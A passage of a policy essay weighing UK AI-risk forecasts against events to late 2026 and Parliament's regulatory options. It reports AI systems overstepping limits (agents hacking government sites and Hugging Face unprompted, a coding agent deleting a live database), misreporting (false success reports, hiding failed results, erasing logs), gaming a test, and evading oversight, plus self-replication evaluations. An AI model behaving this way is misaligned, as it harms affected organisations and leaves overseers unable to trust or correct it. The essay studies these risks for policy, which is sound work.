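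| Lords: it is "highly likely" that none will within a decade | 10–20% chance that one would | Open until February 2034 |

The last row is odd because a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential disaster by 2034 is an alarming estimate, yet the committee called such fears exaggerated. In the same passage the peers also wrote of a "remote chance", which on the yardstick means 5 per cent or less. They probably meant the smaller figure, but an official deciding how much to spend on the risk could not tell which they meant.

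The prediction most likely to come true was that unforeseen risks would emerge, and it did so at least twice. Government analysts had defined a threat as a risk "involving an actor with intent", so their list mostly covered what criminals, terrorists and propagandists might do. They mentioned unpredictable AI systems only in passing and left out people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The AI Security Institute has since found that over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social contact.

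### Cyber attacks

The peers expected language models to make existing crimes easier over the next three years, with effects in the "minor to moderate" bands of the national risk scale. Their catastrophic risks included agents that roam the internet with little supervision, carry out sophisticated hacks and pay for what they need. Research at the time suggested that no such agent existed.

In tests, AI models have moved a long way towards carrying out cyberattacks on their own. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks, which normally require ten years' experience. For a few more months, models still struggled with the institute's simulated company networks, where an attacker has to get many steps right in sequence. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a new version of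 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish both networks, one in six out of ten attempts and the other in three.

The testers also track the length of the tasks that models can finish on their own, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 they cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. These results came from small, undefended networks that the model could already access at the start, and only six of the shorter exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. The testers limited how much text a model could process, which made the models look weaker than they are.

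In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model that September to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. Claude also produced false reports of success, and outside experts complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to check its account. If the account is right, the government's prediction held only because people still made those few decisions.

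Attacks run mostly by AI have therefore been documented, but the risk of a catastrophic one is still inferred. The damage AI adds is also hard to isolate. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the cost of cyber attacks, put the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion, a loss that can be explained without AI. A loss of that size already falls in the "significant" band, one below "catastrophic".

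### Agents that nobody told to attack

In 2023, *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, said that AI agents "currently struggle to perform most tasks" because they got stuck in loops and could not correct their own mistakes.

By July 2025, AI agents were useful enough to be given work in which they could do damage. That month, a coding agent made by the American company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found agents getting round limits on their internet access from 6 March 2026, and possibly from November 2025. Its timeline includes a hack of RubyGems, a library of shared software, that began on 5 May, and attempts to hack three providers of public data over the next seven weeks. In July, OpenAI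 agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised.

An Australian case shows most clearly how such an incident reaches a government. An OpenAI agent got behind the public pages of a health-spending statistics portal. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal had denied the agent information and the agent then "scaled the fence", although nobody had asked it to. The agent reached no personal data. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, while The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* puts it in June. Cable and colleagues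 record an attempt on a different Australian health body on 20 and 21 June, so the press may have treated two events as one.

OpenAI told the Australian government of the breach on 10 September, about eight to twelve weeks after it happened, in an email to a department's general address. Australia's own security agencies had not noticed it. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

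The North American attempts were cruder and failed. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traced more than 200,000 requests sent to a US Department of Education site on a single day in June. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question about school counsellors and bullying, from a set that Google wrote to test web research. The researchers also found attempts on Canada's national archive, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. They saw no sign in this data that agents had reached anything private.

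Asymmetric Security, a firm that studied the Australian and other cases, found that agents had used private accounts and temporary email addresses that concealed some of their activity, but it could not tell whether they had done so deliberately (The Straits Times, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, 2026). OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research.

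In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AISI, an Anthropic model with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards attacked a real software project outside the exercise. AISI reported in October that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario, newer models attacked less often, but their outputs also mentioned being in a test more often, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

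The risk is now real, though the harm so far has been slight: an embarrassed health department, some exposed statistics, a deleted database and a good deal of work for investigators. It is harder to say whether the risk is identifiable. Albanese could name the company, but his officials were not sure what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them twelve days after its email.

### Biological weapons

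By December 2026 the evidence for this risk still came only from tests. The peers could already consider one reported in June 2023 by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues, in which chatbots named pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and outlined how people might obtain them. The committee pointed out that an attacker would still need some expertise, the materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.

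AI models can now supply some scientific expertise. The AI Security Institute found that the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than people with doctorates on open-ended biology questions, and almost 90 per cent higher on questions about failed experiments. In another study, people without scientific training wrote plans for a virus experiment. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean just over half of the AI group did.

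Someone with a workable plan still has to carry it out in a laboratory. The institute reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which is more worrying than a model's good exam score. Yet in late 2025 models could not design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that geneticists use as a tool, from start to finish. Developers have also made models harder to misuse. Experts got past one model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, but took more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later.

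The government's prediction about physical supplies fits what has happened. A soldier who blew up a truck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025 had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the explosion, according to local police, but he used fireworks and fuel. The three years since the first warnings offer mild reassurance that few people both want to carry out a biological attack and are able to. They are weaker evidence about the future, because better models would change how many people are able to.

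### Loss of control

People may count the agent incidents as early steps towards losing control of AI, but the incidents fall short of an actual loss of control. The agents acted outside human oversight for weeks, but Australia closed the portal and OpenAI could investigate its own systems. The evidence for anything worse consists of tests and arguments.

An AI system might try to escape control by copying itself to other computers. On 11 simplified tasks that would help with this, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. They were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and poor at the later ones, such as staying on a machine once there. The AI Security Institute, whose findings came out in December 2025, thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world. It had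 seen no model try unprompted to copy itself or deliberately do badly in a test. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried, unsuccessfully, to erase or alter their own activity logs during internal tests.

Stuart Russell told the peers that language models lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would seem to need to overcome human resistance. The length of task a model can finish is a rough measure of that ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports lengths of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Most of the tasks involve software, and a day's programming is far from a long-term plan to defeat an opponent, though models that can do it have advanced well beyond getting stuck in loops.

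The other marker is how much AI speeds up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even before the redactions, the evidence METR saw was open to several interpretations.

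In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extends the trend. If each gain in speed produces a further gain, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra's word "naive" is a fair warning against relying heavily on this argument. The compounding might stop because computing power runs short or because experiments take time that AI cannot shorten. AISI's November warning to the prime minister concerned the same feedback. The peers thought it highly likely that the next decade would pass without an existential disaster, but they were judging systems that could not yet help much with their own development. Their judgment may still prove right, though some of the reasons for it no longer hold.

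### Elections and jobs

Election interference was the feared risk with the firmest date, because a general election was due by January 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, expected deepfake campaigns to become more advanced before then. Dame Angela McLean told the Lords committee she was "extremely worried". Lyric Jain, whose company tracks disinformation, estimated that the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million and that private individuals could now produce comparable material for $1,000. In the committee's reasonable worst case, interference would undermine confidence in a national election and leave people disputing the result for years.

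The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the campaign for Britain's July 2024 election and found no evidence that they had changed the result. It reached a similar conclusion about the American election that November. The forecasters were right that people would make fakes cheaply, but wrong, or at least early, about the effect. A ten-thousandfold fall in the cost of propaganda matters less if voters ignore most of it and already have more than they can read.

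Researchers could miss a small effect in a close contest, and models have become more persuasive since, according to the AI Security Institute. Nobody has shown that the government's taskforce and election cell made the difference, though some people will credit them with the quiet outcome. The episode is best read as a false alarm for 2024. The government's response cost little because it was mostly monitoring and public advice.

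Job losses have the longest record of early warnings. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two". In the decade that followed, automation did not cause mass unemployment. The peers expected language models to cause some disruption, but not imminent, widespread job losses.

Researchers have so far observed limited job losses, mostly among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found a similar pattern that year in British firms, where junior posts fell most. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using records from thousands of Danish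 workplaces, found almost no effect on pay or hours. Higher interest rates and a slowdown after the 2021 hiring boom could explain part of the American and British results. All three studies also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can finish far longer tasks. There is therefore real but disputed evidence of harm to some young workers, while the risk to everyone else remains hypothetical.

### How much warning there was

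Whether it is safe to wait before regulating depends on how much warning there is and how long it takes to respond. The agent break-ins and the AI-run cyber attack now allow a first, rough comparison of the two.

How early the warnings came depends on whether arguments count or only test results. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argued that AI would come to automate cyber attacks, more than seven years before the case Anthropic disclosed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described how a system might do damage while pursuing an innocent goal, almost ten years before the break-ins of 2026. The first test results came in 2024. In February, Fang and colleagues showed that agents built on GPT-4 could hack practice websites unaided. In September, OpenAI reported that its o1 model, faced with a broken hacking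 exercise, had exploited a fault in the test system to get the answer.

| Danger | First argument | First test result | First real case | From test to real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber attack run mostly by AI | February 2018 | February 2024 | September 2025 | 19 months |
| Agents that break into systems unprompted | June 2016 | September 2024 | May 2026 | 20 months |
| AI help with a biological attack | Before 2023 | June 2023 | None known | 42 months so far |

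Someone else could choose different first tests and shift these intervals by several months. The two completed ones rest on a single event each.

The British state's responses since 2019 have varied far more in speed.

| Response | Decision to act | When it took effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | White paper, April 2019 | First enforceable duties, March 2025 | 71 months |
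| Ban on models tuned to make abuse images | Announcement, February 2025 | Became law, April 2026 | 14 months |
| A state body that tests frontier models | £100 million for a taskforce, April 2023 | Testing from November 2023 | 7 months |
| Law on frontier AI | King's Speech, July 2024 | No bill by December 2026 | 29 months so far |

If ministers had begun work on a broad regime like the Online Safety Act on the day of the first test result, and Parliament and Ofcom had moved as fast as they did on that Act, the new duties would have taken effect more than four years after the first real case. A frontier AI bill has not yet started that process. Platforms faced their first duties exactly three years after ministers introduced the Online Safety Bill, so at that pace a frontier bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2030.

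Other precedents were faster. The ban on abuse-image models took 14 months because it was narrow and went into a bill that ministers were already preparing. The testing institute needed no statute. In March 2020 Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week. Twenty months is enough to pass a short law, set up an institution or create an emergency power, but apparently too little to set up a regime in which a regulator has to consult on codes of practice and hire hundreds of people.

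A government would have had time for the full regime only if it had started in 2016 or 2018, acting on the arguments alone. Nobody had built a useful language model by then, so it would very likely have regulated the wrong thing. By the time tests showed what to regulate, there was too little time left to set up the full regime.

The first real cases were also mild. If the harm that matters is a grave one, such as an agent shutting down a hospital, then it has not yet happened and the break-ins of 2026 are a further warning. Nobody knows how much time remains before such a harm occurs.

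### What each side can claim

These three years give some support to people who would wait for evidence. No catastrophe happened, the election scare passed, and agents first went wrong in small ways, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected of badly behaved systems. A frontier AI law drafted in 2023 might well have missed the problem, because the leading proposals tied duties to the computing power used in training, while the problem came from agents doing ordinary web research.

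Narayanan and Kapoor's policy depends on evidence reaching the government, but in these cases it arrived late and partly by luck. Australia learned of the breach from the company responsible. A few researchers discovered the American attempts a hundred days after the event, when they thought to look at copies of the traffic that a Portuguese web archive had kept. Narayanan and Kapoor already support compulsory incident reporting, and the events of 2026 show that it is essential to their position.

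The incidents blur the line that campaigners focused on present harms have often drawn between real and hypothetical risks. Rogue agents have now caused documented harm, so campaigners who want regulators to start from documented harms have no principled reason to leave them out. But ranked by damage already done, rogue agents belong near the bottom, because abuse images and biased decisions hurt far more people over the same period than a break-in at a statistics portal. The case for giving agents priority rests on what they might do next, which is the kind of reasoning these campaigners distrust.

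Supporters of preparation were right that the first real cases would arrive before the law. They have yet to show that the delay did serious damage, because a frontier AI act in force by 2025 would have prevented little harm that we know of. Their record as forecasters is also mixed. Some of the people who warned about agents warned just as confidently about the 2024 elections, and a government that had responded to every warning with binding rules would have restricted political speech for no visible benefit. The record does support modest preparation that shortens the response, since 20 months is enough time to finish a bill only if officials have already drafted it.

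### Events without precedent

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent, the first would give three years without one a 99.7 per cent chance and the second about 86 per cent. An observer who initially thought each equally likely to be right should, after three such years, favour the first by only 54 to 46. If the Lords committee's three-year prediction comes true in February, it would therefore do little to settle the disagreement between its members and their critics.

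Suppose two forecasters disagree about the risk, and the second expects the danger to begin only with the systems of 2030. Three quiet years before then don't favour either forecaster, because both predicted them. The absence of human extinction so far can't show whether the risk was tiny or large, because anyone able to look back at the record will find that extinction hasn't happened.

Small incidents are more informative, since they show that a mechanism works outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how many occur for each large one. Aviation investigators can learn from decades of reports which near misses tend to come before crashes, but no comparable record exists for AI agents. Another hundred harmless break-ins might mean that a serious one is close, or that agents which stray are mostly looking for trivial information.

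## The choices before Parliament and ministers in 2026

Ministers had to respond to the break-ins by AI agents without knowing whether a serious one would happen soon. On 4 September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and what rules required anyone to report such an incident. Later that month Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs another Commons committee, that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

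By early December ministers had picked a few of those interventions: changes to a cyber security bill, more money for defences and an appeal for an international agreement. Byrne's committee wanted much more, but the business secretary had rejected a law on frontier AI.

### The October measures and the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and for data centres and outside IT providers. It requires these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers proposed using the bill against dangers from AI itself. They promised to look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to explore stronger protection against loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade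 human oversight". The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work out how to respond to incidents involving agents. Such incidents might spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

In July 2025 the government left loss of control out of its chapter on AI as a long-term risk. Fifteen months later it was considering legal protection against that danger for hospitals and utilities, whereas the 2022 instruction had been to leave hypothetical risks alone. But ministers promised only to "explore" and "look at" measures, and left the details to talks with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. The work already under way was defensive. In two pilots, AI had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems.

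Near-miss reports would be the best evidence of how often harmless break-ins lead to damaging ones, but they are also the hardest to obtain. A hospital knows when its booking system has failed, but it may never notice that an AI agent entered its network and left. The agent's developer may find the break-in in its logs, as OpenAI did in the Australian case, but it has a reason not to disclose it. A reporting duty that applied only to hospitals and utilities would therefore miss many of these incidents.

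In mid-October the government tabled a new clause to the bill that would apply directly to developers. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that refused. The power would depend on who uses a developer's model, so a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relied on its model.

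This would partly close the gap the 2022 paper left around developers of general-purpose models. It would not cover a model that no essential service used, including one its developer was still running only in-house.

Smith complains that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving probably one day for scrutiny. The complaint is fair for a power this broad. Ministers can save a year or more by adding AI to a bill already before Parliament, much as they did with abuse-image generators, but MPs and peers then have little time to ask who counts as a critical supplier or what would justify an inspection.

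The bill was still not law when Burnham addressed the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He cited the recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to show why stronger defences matter. But ministers have promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the new rules should apply to government services, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

### Acting on a "highly uncertain" warning

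Burnham's statement drew on a four-page letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had sent him the day before. They argue that AI is doing more of the work of building AI, and that people cannot yet check that work reliably.

Companies supplied the evidence for the first trend. According to the letter, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Each company chose what to count, and heavy use of agents does not show that the research was useful.

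The evidence on oversight comes from AISI's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them. That rose to 51 per cent when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers who hope to use AI to supervise AI would have expected the extra information to help. The model suspected a test in 85 per cent of runs, so its behaviour in ordinary use may differ.

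De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

That phrase describes the directors' confidence in their own judgment, so it isn't on the government's probability yardstick and does not mean that the probability is low. In the terms of the National Risk Register, the directors gave a confidence rating but no likelihood.

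A minister can't show from such a warning alone that an expensive restriction is worth its cost. Paying to learn more is easier to justify. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost £100 billion, that a restriction costing £2 billion a year would halve its probability, and that experts are evenly split between an annual chance of 1 per cent and one of 10 per cent.

If the lower figure is right, the restriction prevents an average loss of £0.5 billion a year, so the country is £1.5 billion worse off. If the higher figure is right, it prevents £5 billion and the country is £3 billion better off. A government that imposes the restriction without knowing which is right gains £750 million a year on average. A government that finds out first, and imposes it only if the chance is 10 per cent, gains £1.5 billion on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to £750 million a year,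 provided the government does so before the catastrophe.

These figures weaken the case for simply waiting, because imposing the restriction is still better on average until the answer is known. If the restriction cost £3 billion a year, however, imposing it without knowing the answer would lose £250 million a year on average, while knowing the answer would be worth £1 billion. The more a measure costs, the stronger the case for finding out first, up to the point where the measure would not be worth its cost even if the worst estimate were true.

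Burnham's response partly fits this reasoning. The Budget had put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. But he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation of their models. If they decline, the government loses the information it most needs. He also did not name a test result, or a level of automation in AI research, at which Britain would go further.

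Burnham also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times. Those attacks are a present harm and justify better defences whatever happens with self-improving AI. However, they are little evidence of whether people could lose control of AI, because people who use AI to break into a network are still directing it.

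### Ten gaps and five approaches

Byrne's committee had already decided that asking companies to cooperate was not enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as HC 689, only five weeks after the inquiry opened, is the most detailed list so far of what British law on frontier AI lacks. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first session with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The MPs then questioned staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials.

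The MPs' argument is partly economic. They cite OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. The committee calculates that this is worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. The bottom of the range would give about £12 billion. The MPs argue that AI will not spread through the economy if people don't trust it, and that managing its risks better would build that trust. This is plausible, but the OECD did not estimate how much of the gain depends on trust.

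The committee praised AISI and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation its work depends on. But the MPs pointed out that this cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that a company discloses an incident, or that anyone acts when AISI and the company disagree about safety. They also thought that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts.

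The table sorts their ten gaps by the kind of power that would fill each one and the evidence required before that power could operate. The committee did not do this sorting.

| Gap in the UK's framework | Kind of power | Evidence needed before it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory access to models (II) | Information and testing | A reason to examine the model |
| Independent verification of safety claims (III) | Information and testing | A developer's claim to check |
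| Mandatory incident reporting (VI) | Information and testing | An incident, or a near miss if the law covers those |
| Protection for whistleblowers (X) | Information and testing | An insider's concern |
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds (I) | Capability threshold | None, but tests help to set the level |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment (IV) | Capability threshold | A test result above the threshold |
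| Safety evidence before release (V) | Capability threshold | A test result above the threshold |
| Safeguards for irreversible release (VIII) | Capability threshold | A test result above the threshold, and a plan to publish the model |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment (VII) | Power to stop | Strong evidence that this model is likely to do serious harm |
| Liability and redress (IX) | Liability after harm | Damage, and proof of who caused it |

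Of the ten options, only liability has to wait until someone has been harmed. Under the wider reading of "hypothetical" from 2022, a risk is hypothetical until it has hurt someone. If ministers applied that reading, they would have to reject most of the other nine options for any new danger.

The committee also set out five approaches and thought that none would be enough alone. Two would suit those who want rules to follow evidence: targeted laws against known risks, and criminal penalties for people who misuse models. Parliament has already used both against abuse images. A third, a digital rights framework with protections and remedies for individuals, is close to what campaigners on present harms have long wanted. A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm would do the most to prepare for hypothetical risks, because it could cover dangers that nobody has listed. The fifth is international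 cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

A general duty to prevent harm would last longer than a list of banned uses, for the same reason that the Health and Safety at Work Act has lasted. But a company that had to prevent all harm could release almost nothing, so developers cannot tell what the duty requires until somebody decides how much risk is acceptable. For the duty to have much effect, Parliament would have to fill the committee's first gap by setting that level itself or appointing someone to set it.

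Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view from evidence about present harms. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a law covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator to enforce it. Both committees want legal duties on the companies that build AI, but this one started from discrimination and privacy rather than frontier models, and the two could still disagree about what a bill should tackle first.

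### One model, four kinds of power

An invented case shows how the four kinds of power differ. An American company finishes training a model that is very good at finding flaws in computer networks. British hospitals want to use it to defend their networks, and a contractor plans to use agents built on it to manage the hospitals' appointments.

In January AISI uses a legal power to obtain the model and the company's own test results. It can do this if it has reason to think that such a model might be dangerous, even if no patient has been injured. In tests on a simulated hospital network, the agents break out of the booking system in three attempts out of ten. If the tests had found nothing, the company would have lost some staff time and perhaps a few weeks, and taken a small risk with its trade secrets.

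Parliament has already decided that a company whose model can break out in this way must contain it on its own premises, limit what the agents can reach, and show before release that the limits work. These extra duties apply even if nobody has proved that an attack is likely. The test that triggers them is the weak point, because a model that breaks out one time in ten would still fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, and a model that recognises tests might do so more often.

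In March the company announces a release date and says that its safeguards are sound, but AISI's testers get past them in a day. A minister who wants to block the release needs evidence, beyond a high test score, that this model with these safeguards is likely to do serious harm and that no milder step would be enough. Blocking it would also hurt the hospitals, which would lose a tool for finding their own weaknesses. Her order could stop sales in Britain, but attackers could use the American version. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, she would have to issue the order before it did.

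Suppose instead that she lets the release go ahead. In June an agent searching for a free appointment breaks into another hospital's system and wipes its operating schedule, and surgeons have to cancel 400 operations. Although the harm is clear, to win compensation the hospital still has to prove which agent caused it, and whether the fault lay with the developer, the contractor or the hospital's own failure to maintain its software. The contractor may also have agreed by contract to take on the developer's liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks that developers have far too much freedom to pass on liability in this way, because the businesses that deploy AI are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm.

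Liability can make developers more careful because they expect to pay for their mistakes. That incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds a company's assets, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Liability therefore works well for harms a company can pay for, such as cancelled operations, but badly for catastrophes.

The January tests matter at every later stage. If AISI had no access to the model, it could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, the minister would have little basis for an order, and the hospital's lawyers would lack the test results and logs they need. So even MPs who would never vote for a power to stop a release have good reason to support a power to obtain information.

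### Access to foreign models

"We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said on 12 October, but he refuses to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and prefers to amend existing bills. The quick ban on abuse-image generators is evidence that this approach can be fast. But if ministers legislate only through separate amendments, nobody has to explain how they fit together. Byrne's committee asked the government for that explanation, in a strategy covering existing, proposed and new laws.

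Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a more fundamental objection on the BBC on 6 December. He said a country that legislated on its own might lose access to frontier models, and that having rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thought it would be counter-productive to legally require independent testing before release. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for such testing to become the norm. The two positions are compatible because companies could follow a norm without a law, but a norm would not bind a company that decided to ignore it.

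Britain depends on foreign AI models. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced ones, and people defending computer systems need them as much as attackers do. Smith gives the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use. A hospital cut off from new models would have to defend itself with older ones.

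The available figures suggest that regulation has had a limited effect on access so far. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK's 7 per cent cannot be the result of a frontier AI law, because Britain does not have one. If the EU's stricter rules explain the whole difference, they affected four releases in every hundred. But these percentages do not show how long the delays lasted or how important the models were, and losing the best model for a year could matter more than losing ten minor ones.

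The effect of a British law would also depend on what it required. A company might leave a market of nearly 70 million people to avoid waiting months for a licence, but it is much less likely to leave because it has to report incidents, particularly if it already does so elsewhere. Reynolds's objection is therefore strongest against powers to delay or stop a release.

Officials also fear that AISI would lose access to American models before their release if the UK created a new regulator. The concern is reasonable, because a company may show more to researchers than to a body that can fine it. But AISI's access was already insecure without a regulator. In September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bypassed AISI for the first time. Just over two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,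 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. By 12 October AISI was evaluating the latest models, after what the Cabinet Office called work with leading developers and the US government. No British law had required the companies to restore access, so they could withhold it again.

Parliament could reduce the risk by leaving AISI as a research body and giving enforcement to another organisation. The enforcer would then need either its own testers or a right to AISI's results, and companies might become as guarded with AISI as they would be with a regulator.

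Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the clause his own government tabled in October. If Smith describes it correctly, the clause would let ministers make foreign developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. This power over suppliers to essential services is narrower than a duty covering every release. But almost any widely used model could end up in a power company or data centre, so an American developer deciding whether to launch in Britain might see little difference.

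Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it already does for other imports. Foreign drug companies, for example, need approval before they can sell medicines here. But a law on sales would not cover everything that worries his committee. It could not control how an American company trains a model or uses it internally, and it could do little about a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped OpenAI's test limits, so British conditions of sale would probably not have stopped them.

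Britain needs other governments to help address those dangers, and Burnham wants an agreement with them through the Manchester Compact. He has proposed four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The leaders' summit under Britain's presidency is not until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

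An agreement that included the United States and China would largely answer Reynolds's objection, because a company could not escape the rules by avoiding Britain. Britain would still need its own law, because a G20 agreement binds governments politically and each country would have to turn it into duties on companies. The committee found that Britain has no mandatory incident reporting and no independent verification of safety claims, both of which Burnham is asking other countries to accept.

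Parliament could pass those duties before the summit and let ministers bring them into force once enough other countries had adopted similar ones. British companies and hospitals would keep their access to new models in the meantime, and Burnham could show other leaders a law that Britain had already passed. But other countries might never follow, and the duties would then never take effect. Parliament could guard against that by setting a date by which ministers must either bring the duties into force or explain to MPs why they have not.
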